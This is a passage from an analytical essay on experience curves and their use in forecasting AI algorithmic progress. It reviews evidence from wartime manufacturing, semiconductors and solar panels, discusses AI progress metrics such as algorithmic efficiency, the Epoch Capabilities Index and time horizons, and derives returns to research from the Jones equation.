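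The contract prices are the weakest evidence for the even split. Their experience effect is not statistically significant when the regression includes an outside trend, and it disappears when each branch has its own trend, though the margins of error are too wide to rule out the original estimate. The labour result holds up under that test, but it depends on whether the regression uses levels of cost or monthly changes. Using levels reduces the outside trend from 2.2% a month to about 0.4%, a small fraction of the average fall.

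Nobody knows exactly how much relevant experience manufacturers had before the war. For fighter aircraft, Lafond and colleagues assumed that this prior experience equalled 20% of wartime output, because American factories had made about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Other assumptions often increase the role of the outside trend, but Lafond and colleagues judge that its share cannot plausibly exceed about 70%. Assuming that manufacturers forgot some of what they had learned also tends to increase the trend's share.

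Two other features of the wartime evidence limit its use in forecasting research. Factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs, while the designs of the technologies that interest forecasters now keep changing. There were also no monthly R&D figures for each product. Military research grew quickly during the war, so both the experience effect and the outside trend may include some of the gains from that research. The estimates therefore measure the improvement that accompanied experience, which includes more than what workers learned by repetition.

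### Ships, equipment and pressure

Studies of single factories and shipyards show in more detail what changed as experience grew, and some attribute much less of the improvement to learning. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant stopped growing when production was scaled down, and rejected cumulative output as the cause of the growth. Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their wider set of products.

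The Liberty cargo ships were the best-known case of learning by doing in the Second World War. American yards built about 2,500 of them between late 1941 and the end of 1944, and labour per ship fell steeply. In 1965 Leonard Rapping attributed the improvement to learning by workers and organisations. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that equipment per worker had risen greatly over time and ship quality had fallen, two changes that earlier studies had missed. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

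Together with changes in production technology and capacity use, these two factors explained almost all of the rise in output per worker. A later version of the study, from 2001, came to the somewhat milder conclusion that learning had been greatly overestimated and that most of the gain came from equipment. In either case, an experience curve fitted to the yard's labour hours would have had a steep slope, mostly because of factors other than practice.

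The orders may still have had an effect. Yards presumably bought equipment because they had so many ships to build. High demand can also raise productivity directly. Wartime aircraft plants met surging demand by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tightest. For a government deciding whether to place a large order, all of these gains count as effects of the order.

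Experience curves may not carry over when inputs grow in different proportions. If automation multiplied AI researchers but not the chips they use for experiments, equipment per researcher would fall, whereas equipment per worker rose at Calship. A slope from a period when researchers and chips grew together would then overstate the effect of adding researchers alone.

In psychology experiments, people who practise a task such as reading inverted text get faster along a similar curve, and the practice clearly causes the improvement. The dispute is over how much of an industry's improvement comes from learning.

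### Memory chips

Semiconductor technology is closer to AI, and the industry has detailed records covering several generations of products. Manufacturers mostly learn to improve yield, the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. As many as 90% may be faulty when production of a new chip begins, but this can fall below 10% once the manufacturer has enough experience. For years, the standard estimate of the industry's learning rate was 28%, based only on a comparison of average prices with total output.

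In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chip. Firms do not publish what each chip costs to make, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it from prices. Prices can fall even when costs do not, because the first firm to sell a new chip can charge a high markup and loses it as rivals arrive. Irwin and Klenow therefore estimated each firm's markup from its market share and how strongly buyers respond to price, then subtracted it from the price. The resulting cost estimates implied learning rates between 10% and 27%, with an average of 20%.

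They also checked the result by adding a time trend to a simplified version of the model. The average learning rate hardly changed, at 18%, but the rates for individual chip generations changed substantially and in opposite directions. With the trend included, the learning rate fell from 18.4% to 1.3% for one-megabit chips and from 16.0% to 6.7% for 16-megabit chips. For four-megabit chips it rose from 18.7% to 31.5%, and the estimated trend implied that cost would have increased over time if experience had stayed constant.

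Time and experience probably rose together too closely within each generation for the regression to separate them, since manufacturers are unlikely to have learned almost nothing from making one generation and an enormous amount from making the next. Results for the older chips were much steadier, with learning rates of 18–22% after adding the trend. The study is better evidence that chip-makers learn from experience than it is for any particular exponent. Irwin and Klenow also could not account for R&D after production began, and an earlier study by Gruber had found no significant learning in this type of chip after allowing for time and current output.

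Experience with one generation of chips seldom helped firms much with the next, making an economically meaningful difference in only two of the seven cases. Several firms without experience of earlier chips entered the market successfully as others left. A firm learned about a third as much from a unit made by another firm as from a unit of its own, but other firms made so many more units that their output contributed more to its experience in total. An analyst who adds up all chips ever made by all firms is therefore generous in assuming that experience carries over fully between generations and that firms learn as much from others' output as from their own.

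More recent work finds an effect of roughly the same size but differs on how far learning spreads. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied chip production from 2004 to 2019 and estimated a learning rate of around 22%. They found that learning carried over between technologies within the same factory, and that large amounts of knowledge crossed borders. Their estimate of learning was much smaller when their model ignored these international effects. They suspect that the knowledge moves through shared customers and suppliers, technology licences and research partnerships. Companies can end those arrangements, so an exponent estimated while knowledge flowed freely may not hold if firms become more secretive.

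*Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of memory chips, estimated less learning once it accounted for firms making several products at once. It also found that learning was stronger early in a chip's life than later, a difference that a single constant exponent would miss.

### Solar panels and the part played by research

For solar panels, researchers have tried to separate the causes by breaking the cost of a panel down into physical and commercial factors, such as the silicon it uses, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight it converts to electricity. They then calculate how much the change in each factor contributed to the fall in cost. In *Beyond the Learning Curve* (2006), Gregory Nemet found that the most important factors were factory size, panel efficiency and the cost of silicon, and that learning from experience only weakly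 explained the changes in these three.

*Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) attributes almost a quarter of the fall in module costs between 1980 and 2012 to greater efficiency alone. It then assigns this and the other changes behind the fall to three broader causes. Public and private R&D contributed most, though economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. Learning by doing contributed less than either.

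These results are compatible with solar's straight experience curve. Growing sales gave companies a reason to pay for research and to build larger factories, and both lowered cost. Similarly, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen found that cost at a chemical company followed production experience most closely for products that had their own R&D projects. Expected production made the research worth paying for. Cumulative output may then be a good proxy for research effort without itself lowering cost.

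Regressions that include research spending directly give similar but fragile results. Söderholm and Sundqvist found for renewable energy that adding a time trend often sharply reduced the apparent effect of experience. When their model also included R&D, the trend mostly reduced the estimated effect of R&D and left the experience coefficient fairly stable. An effect attributed to the passage of time may therefore be attributable to research.

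The clearest evidence that progress does not need production comes from *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015), which examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly before any commercial production. The gains came from ordinary R&D methods, which Funk and Magee group as new materials, process changes and smaller features. Wright's law in its usual form cannot explain these gains, because cumulative production was zero throughout.

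This evidence is somewhat encouraging for AI, because an experience curve for AI research would use cumulative research effort, which can grow even when production is zero. Funk and Magee's cases suggest that curves based on cumulative production often leave out the variable that matters most, and that a curve based on research effort at least includes it. But the cases do not show that doubling research effort brings a fixed proportional gain, or any particular gain.

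The patent study by Magee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a research-based curve, because it found that costs fell exponentially even where patenting did not grow exponentially. Two possible explanations are that improvements in one field depend on discoveries in many others, which a count of its own patents leaves out, and that patents are a poor measure of effort. If neither is right, progress may depend less on a field's own effort than any experience curve assumes.

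### How much of the slope to count as causal

In the simpler form of Nordhaus's formula, the fitted slope is p/g. If the true exponent is w, the causal fraction of the slope is wg/p, which equals the share of the fall in cost due to experience. In the wartime records, that share was 67% for labour hours, 40% for unit costs and 46% for contract prices. A forecaster with a slope from a period of steady growth, and no better information, might therefore treat about half of it as causal, with two-fifths to two-thirds as a reasonable range.

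That range describes averages over many products. For a single technology, the fraction of improvement caused by experience could be anywhere from almost none, as Thompson's shipyard suggests, to nearly all. It could be higher for AI research because the outside progress in factory data includes R&D, much of which a curve based on research effort would count as experience. It could also be lower, because faster chips and ideas from other fields would have improved AI software whatever its researchers did. Success also attracts money for more research, so progress can increase research effort, just as lower prices can increase sales. Half is a starting estimate that should be replaced when there is better evidence from AI itself.

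The half of the slope that isn't causal should not simply disappear from the forecast. It stands for progress that happened, and the natural assumption is that it continues at its old yearly pace. The forecast then has two parts:

future yearly fall in log cost = h + w × (future growth in log experience)

In the earlier example with a 20% learning rate, yearly growth in log experience rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the fitted slope is 0.32. If half of that slope is causal, w = 0.16, and the other half becomes an outside trend of h = 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.048. Log cost then falls by 0.048 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.144 a year, which leaves cost at 49% of its starting level after five years. The full experience curve gives 38%, and the time trend gives 62%. Using a causal share of two-fifths or two-thirds instead of half changes the result only to 51% or 45%.

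The causal share of the slope matters far more when research effort accelerates as sharply as it might in AI. In the illustration where the doubling time of effort shortens from 16 months to four, methods become 2.8 times as efficient after two years under the time trend and 64 times as efficient under the full experience curve. If half the slope is causal, efficiency doubles 3.75 times in those two years, a gain of about 13-fold. The same past data give a gain of about 10-fold if the causal share is two-fifths and 23-fold if it is two-thirds.

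## Choosing measures of progress and of experience in AI research

AI research has no agreed unit of output or of practice, unlike an aircraft factory, where a forecaster can count finished aircraft and look up what each one cost. The forecaster must therefore choose both measures, and the choice largely determines the exponent of the experience curve. When progress and experience both grow at steady rates, the exponent is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor for progress divided by the logarithm of the one for experience. Published estimates can support an exponent of 0.79, with efficiency tripling each year while experience quadruples, or of 2.5, with efficiency growing tenfold and experience 2.5-fold.

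### Algorithmic efficiency

Analysts usually have to infer algorithmic efficiency from models that differ in size, training data and date all at once.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this statistically. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicted standard collections of text. Prediction error, or loss, falls in a regular way as developers enlarge a model (N adjustable parameters) and train it on more text (D words or word fragments). Ho and colleagues added the date to this relationship:

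loss = k₁ · N^(−α) · e^(−ut) + k₂ · D^(−β) · e^(−vt)

Here t is time in years, and u and v are the rates at which better methods lower the loss. One year of better methods helps as much as multiplying N by e^(u/α) and D by e^(v/β). Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a year of better methods is equivalent to adding u/α + v/β to the natural logarithm of compute. In the preferred version of the model, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a gain of a little under 3-fold a year.

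This formula depends on the date but not on research effort. Any yearly series generated from it is therefore a time trend, and a forecaster would learn nothing from finding that a time trend fits it better than an experience curve. The estimate can be used as an average rate for the period, but comparing the two rules requires a separate measurement of efficiency at each date.

A simpler method is to fix a capability level, find each model that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach it, and draw a line through those models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. On average across capability levels, weighted by judgement, the required compute fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. The median across levels was 16-fold a year.

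With so few models on each line, the estimated slope can be far off. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, gives an example in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over 12 months, that fivefold gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million-fold a year. Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year for all training, but stresses how uncertain this is.

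| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (learning to predict text), 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5- to 64-fold |
| All training, as of early 2026 | 10-fold | 2- to 50-fold |
| Catching up with an earlier frontier, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold, around a forecast of 20-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The 3-fold figure excludes post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models alone brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. A forecaster who put the older 3-fold figure and the newer tenfold figure in one series would see a sharp acceleration, some of it due only to the change in definition.

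Matching an existing model is also easier than building a better one. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early case that kept 97% of its larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting includes only the small model's training compute, not the large model's. Distillation can't take a developer past the best existing model, so the 16- to 60-fold figures are better for predicting how soon followers will match today's leaders than how fast the leaders will advance.

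Estimates also depend on the statistical method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used three methods and estimated growth of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold a year. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

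Analysts disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress even for a single, modest target. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cost about $43,000 to train. A program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests dividing this reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the machines, and 8-fold from better training text. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attribute a 700-fold gain to algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. However, they measure progress by prediction loss, while the nanochat comparison uses test scores.

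If better training data counts as progress, the cost of producing it should count as effort. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the recent gain in efficiency, and notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. A curve that includes the gains from data but counts only researchers and chips as effort will make research look more productive than it is.

A forecaster can also count efficiency gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of capacity, a larger cluster reduces this to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers achieved a 1.5-fold gain, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would double-count that gain by adding it as better software.

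### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some of what looks like accumulated research comes from larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when they tried to reproduce the historical efficiency gain by experiment. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most single changes less than doubled efficiency. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. The estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

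Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. For an easy loss target, Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs. For a harder target, they needed 29 times less. The gap widens because loss falls faster with compute in a Transformer. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, suppose loss is proportional to C^(−p) for the old design and C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. If the new design can match the old one with f times less compute, setting the two losses equal gives

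f(C) = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

The advantage therefore grows as a power of compute, even without further invention. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to a large 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At that size, the switch to Transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7, and everything else added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose value depends on compute made up 88% of that gain.

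Measured progress depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of improved Transformers whose design stays the same while their training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, as it did in notable training runs. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

Those two rates imply an exponent on compute of about 0.35, so each doubling of training compute raises apparent efficiency by 27%. This is large enough to distort an experience curve. If measured efficiency triples each year and 1.63-fold of that comes from larger runs, the remaining gain is only 1.84-fold. Hiring more researchers, or running more AI ones, would speed up only that remaining gain unless training runs grew faster too. The gain from larger runs resembles the outside progress in Nordhaus's equations, except that it depends on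 chips and would stop if training runs stopped growing.

The exact split is uncertain because the largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers four or five orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or post-training. When they varied the difference in slopes by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still explained most of the gain, so scale dependence probably matters for the period up to 2023. It explains less of the progress since then. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data can explain that more easily.

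### The price of a given capability

The price of reaching a given level of capability looks most like the unit cost on Wright's chart. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. For each benchmark, Roodman found the cheapest way of reaching a given score at successive dates, as *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. According to Roodman and Bye, that is four times as fast as the decline in cost for DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the decline for lithium batteries.

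The price of reaching a particular score can fall much faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. A forecaster should therefore average over many scores and use the same set throughout.

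Price is a poor measure of research progress because it reflects the cost of running a model, while algorithmic efficiency concerns the cost of training one. Price also falls when chips get cheaper or when competition forces sellers to accept lower margins, the same problem Irwin and Klenow faced with memory chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. To isolate software, it looked only at models anyone can download and run, which reduces the effect of competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* attributes most of that to distillation, which depends on someone first building a better large model.

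An experience curve needs the price of a fixed score. The average price that customers pay per token (a word fragment that models read or write) also depends on which models they choose, because tokens from different models are not the same product. According to data from the spending platform Ramp, reported by Fortune (2026), American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. That 41% fall is smaller than the fall in the cost of a fixed score over a single quarter.

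Even then, there is no price to measure until some model reaches the score. Price trends can show how quickly today's abilities will become cheap, but not when new ones will arrive.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks don't last long enough to track the frontier. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which nearly every new model scores close to the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers. Its basic equation is

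expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(ECI − d)))

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply its scores rise with capability. A model whose ECI equals d should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

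To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the ECI has no built-in time trend, unlike the 2024 efficiency estimate. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. Since November 2026, Epoch AI has used a Bayesian model that gives each result a range of plausible values.

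The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The 15% difference between their scores therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Taking the logarithm of an ECI score is a mistake, because the zero is arbitrary and the index already behaves like a logarithm, having risen roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A forecaster should plot the score itself against the logarithm of experience.

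Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues equate a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute (one unit of natural logarithm) with about 6.5 points, so a tenfold increase corresponds to about 15. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore roughly equivalent to an 8.6-fold increase in effective compute each year.

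How much of that is due to better software depends on how fast training compute grew. If it grew at its long-run pace of 4- to 5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would have had to grow only about 2-fold a year to account for the rest. If training compute hardly grew, efficiency would have had to grow by nearly the full 8.6-fold, close to Ho's best guess of ten. Data on training compute since 2024 are too scarce to show how fast it grew. The conversion also assumes that better software and more compute raise the ECI in the same way, but Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption.

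The ECI doesn't measure the cost of running a model or anything its benchmarks don't test. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Developers may also tune models to do well on the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers its framework as a way to detect sudden acceleration, but Epoch AI notes that the method assumes a single break in the trend, and a real acceleration might be gradual.

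### Time horizons

A time horizon expresses capability as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure. Its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log H − log T)))

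Here T is how long the task takes a person and H is the system's 50% time horizon. This is the ECI's equation with human time in place of an estimated difficulty, which gives the result a unit that people can understand. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If s is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system that completes half of all four-hour tasks would complete four-fifths of one-hour tasks.

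In its original 2025 study, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As with the ECI, this growth comes from both better software and larger training runs.

The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. A long task may consist of many easy steps, and someone new to a project takes longer than a colleague who knows it. The tasks also need clear instructions and a reliable way to check the result, and research often lacks both. Estimates become imprecise when a system completes most of the longest tasks, because few failures remain to show where its limit lies. The measure is still attractive for AI research because it can show roughly which parts of a researcher's work a system could take over. A doubling from one minute to two frees much less of a researcher's time than a doubling from one day to two, so equal growth in the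 horizon need not mean equal growth in research output.

### What corresponds to a unit produced

Deployed use is the most literal match for factory output, because companies sell answers and each token served is a unit made. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a public dataset on ChatGPT use built from the metadata of 8.3 million messages, along with survey evidence that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A company learns to serve users more cheaply as it serves more of them, and may also learn where its models fail. But a laboratory could invent a better training method without serving anyone, just as the technologies that Funk and Magee studied improved before commercial production began.

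Cumulative training compute measures a different kind of output, the models themselves. It has the longest data series, with growth of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth, however, the latest year accounts for 78% of all the training compute ever used, so the running total adds almost no information about accumulated practice beyond what the size of the latest runs already shows. Any correlation with efficiency could come from the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe, in which larger runs get more out of old inventions.

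The number of experiments is closer to what Arrow meant by experience, since each experiment is an attempt at a new problem. Outsiders can estimate it by dividing experiment compute by the size of a typical experiment, but the estimate depends heavily on how that size changes. If experiment compute grows 3.3-fold a year and experiments stay the same size, their number grows at the same rate. If each experiment has to grow in step with the largest training runs, at 4.5-fold a year, their number falls by 27% a year. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute. A simple count also gives the same weight to a quick check of one setting and a month-long test of a new design.

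### What corresponds to research spending

Researcher-years and experiment compute are inputs to research, so they correspond to an R&D budget. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures on both. Total staff at leading AI companies grew about 2- to 3-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, although staff numbers include people who do no research. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and the final training of released models took the rest. Cunningham and colleagues use growth in the total stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, as a proxy for growth in experiment compute.

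Company spending is another possible measure of research effort. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, but these totals include the cost of serving customers. A dollar also buys more computing each year but less of a researcher's time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index fits this mixture, so nobody can yet reliably convert AI research budgets into a measure of effort that accounts for price changes.

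Neither people nor chips are enough alone. Headcount would stay flat if AI systems took over the research, just when effort was growing fastest. Experiment compute would miss the extra ideas and code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore combine the inputs by their shares of spending:

growth in research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of each input)

Spending shares work as weights because a company that minimises its costs spends until an extra dollar on any input brings the same benefit. Suppose salaries make up a third of spending and experiment compute the rest. If headcount grows 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute 3.3-fold, research effort grows 3-fold. The assumption holds less well when companies can't buy all the chips they want, because their spending then understates how much another chip would be worth.

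The sum should also include a third input, the compute used to run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on it, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (AI systems writing code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share began at 0.1%, for example, it ended at 10%. With weights fixed at the start of the period, this growth would barely affect the sum, so a forecaster has to update the weights as spending shifts.

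Cumulative research effort is the running total of this combined series. At 3-fold yearly growth, two-thirds of all the effort so far took place in the latest year, so the starting value matters less than it did for the manufacturers in Lafond and colleagues' study. This also makes the total sensitive to errors in recent data, which are the hardest data to get.

For predicting how automation will affect AI software, progress is best measured by algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training scale, and experience by cumulative research effort. Other pairs of measures are suited to different questions.

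| Measure of progress | Measure of experience | Question the pairing can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training scale | Cumulative research effort from people, AI systems and experiment compute | How much would AI software speed up if research effort jumped? |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Cumulative researcher-years | How much progress accompanied each doubling of human research while chips also grew? |
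| Algorithmic efficiency at several training scales | Compute in the largest training runs | How much of the measured gain would stop if training runs stopped growing? |
| Algorithmic efficiency at a fixed training scale | Cumulative number of experiments | Does it take more experiments than before to find each improvement? |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | Cumulative deployed use | How fast will existing capabilities become cheaper as use spreads? |
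| ECI | Cumulative research effort, with training compute entered separately | How fast will the best models improve if research effort and chips grow at different rates? |
| Time horizon at a stated success rate | Cumulative research effort, with training compute entered separately | When might AI systems complete research tasks of a given length? |

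## Fitting the curve to research effort

Charles Jones proposed an equation in 1995 for how research effort turns into progress, to explain productivity growth across a whole economy. Most published models of automated AI research use some version of it. Under one simplifying assumption, the equation becomes Wright's law with cumulative research effort in place of cumulative production, so a forecaster can read the published estimates as experience exponents.

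### From the Jones equation to Wright's law

For AI software, where A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, the Jones equation is

dA/dt = θ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is how fast efficiency improves. On the right, θ is a constant that depends on the units, λ is how strongly the speed responds to effort, and β is how quickly further progress gets harder.

Suppose first that λ = 1, so that doubling effort doubles the speed of progress. Collecting the terms in A on the left gives

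A^(β−1) dA = θ · R dt

The effort that researchers spend in a short time, R dt, is also the amount by which cumulative effort S grows in that time. Adding up both sides from a starting date, when efficiency was A₀ and cumulative effort was S₀, gives

A^β − A₀^β = βθ · (S − S₀)

If S₀ includes all the effort it took to reach A₀, then A₀^β equals βθS₀, the starting terms cancel, and

A = (βθS)^(1/β)

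The training compute needed for a given capability is 1/A, and is therefore proportional to S^(−1/β). This is Wright's law with required compute in place of unit cost, cumulative research effort S in place of cumulative production, and b = 1/β. A wrong guess at S₀ bends the early part of the log-log line but has little effect once S has grown much larger.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation for other values of λ as well. In general, A^β grows in line with the running total of R^λ instead of the running total of R. If effort grows at a steady rate g, then S also grows at g, while the running total of R^λ grows at λg. The second total is therefore proportional to S^λ, and

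A is proportional to S^(λ/β)

The exponent λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. When λ = 1, Wright's law holds exactly, and it also holds for any other λ as long as effort grows steadily.

### Crowding and harder ideas

A value of λ below 1 means that researchers get in each other's way. Two teams may test the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". The size of this effect cannot be estimated from a period of steady growth alone, because the slope depends only on the ratio λ/β.

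Suppose two fields both have r = 1, but λ and β are both 1 in the first and both 0.5 in the second. With steady growth in effort, the two have identical records. If effort then suddenly rises tenfold in both and continues growing at its old rate, progress immediately becomes 10 times as fast in the first field but only 3.2 times as fast (10^0.5) in the second. Both eventually become ten times as efficient as they would have been without the jump, but the second, more crowded field takes longer to get there. Fitting Wright's law to cumulative effort assumes the first field's faster response.

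The parameter β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the total effort required by 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes twice as much new effort as the one before if β is 1, and eight times as much if β is 3. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

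### The return to research as a learning rate

Because r takes the place of b, the same formula converts it into a learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−r)

An r of 0.32 corresponds to a learning rate of 20%, the classic figure for aircraft. An r of 1 corresponds to a learning rate of 50%, because each doubling of effort halves the required compute. Forecasters focus on 1 because, in the simplest models of fully automated research, progress can keep accelerating only if r is above it.

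A rate of 50% looks extraordinary beside the 20–26% published for solar panels, but the two numbers count different kinds of experience. A factory's curve counts units. As units get cheaper, each one takes less work, so cumulative work grows more slowly than cumulative output. If unit cost is proportional to X^(−b), the total cost of everything made so far is proportional to X^(1−b), and unit cost falls with that total by an exponent of

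b / (1 − b)

For aircraft, b = 0.32, so this exponent is 0.47. The same factory therefore has a learning rate of 20% for each doubling of cumulative aircraft built and 28% for each doubling of cumulative labour.

The gap is much wider in the chip industry. Irwin and Klenow found that the cost of a memory chip fell by about 20% with each doubling of the number made. Forethought's note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the recent return to all inputs into chip research at about 5, which is a learning rate of 97%. Irwin and Klenow measured how manufacturers got better at making a given chip, whereas Forethought's figure covers the invention of better chips and counts research instead of production. Forecasters should therefore compare returns to AI research with returns to research in other fields, and use factory learning rates only to check the logic.

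### Measuring r from two growth rates

The usual way to estimate r takes two numbers. Dividing the Jones equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If g_A is constant, the right side must be constant too. Effort pushes it up at a rate of λg_R, where g_R is the growth rate of effort, and rising difficulty pushes it down at a rate of βg_A. The two must cancel, so λg_R = βg_A, and therefore

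r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

Growth rates here are in natural logarithms, so tripling in a year counts as 1.10. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year and that the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute do too, which gives r = 1.10/1.10 = 1. They leave out the compute that runs AI researchers. That compute has grown rapidly of late, so including it would make g_R larger and r smaller.

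Like the fitted slope in Nordhaus's analysis of learning curves, this ratio is too high by h/g_R, where h is the yearly progress that does not depend on the effort being counted. None of the estimates below corrects for this, although some of the papers discuss it.

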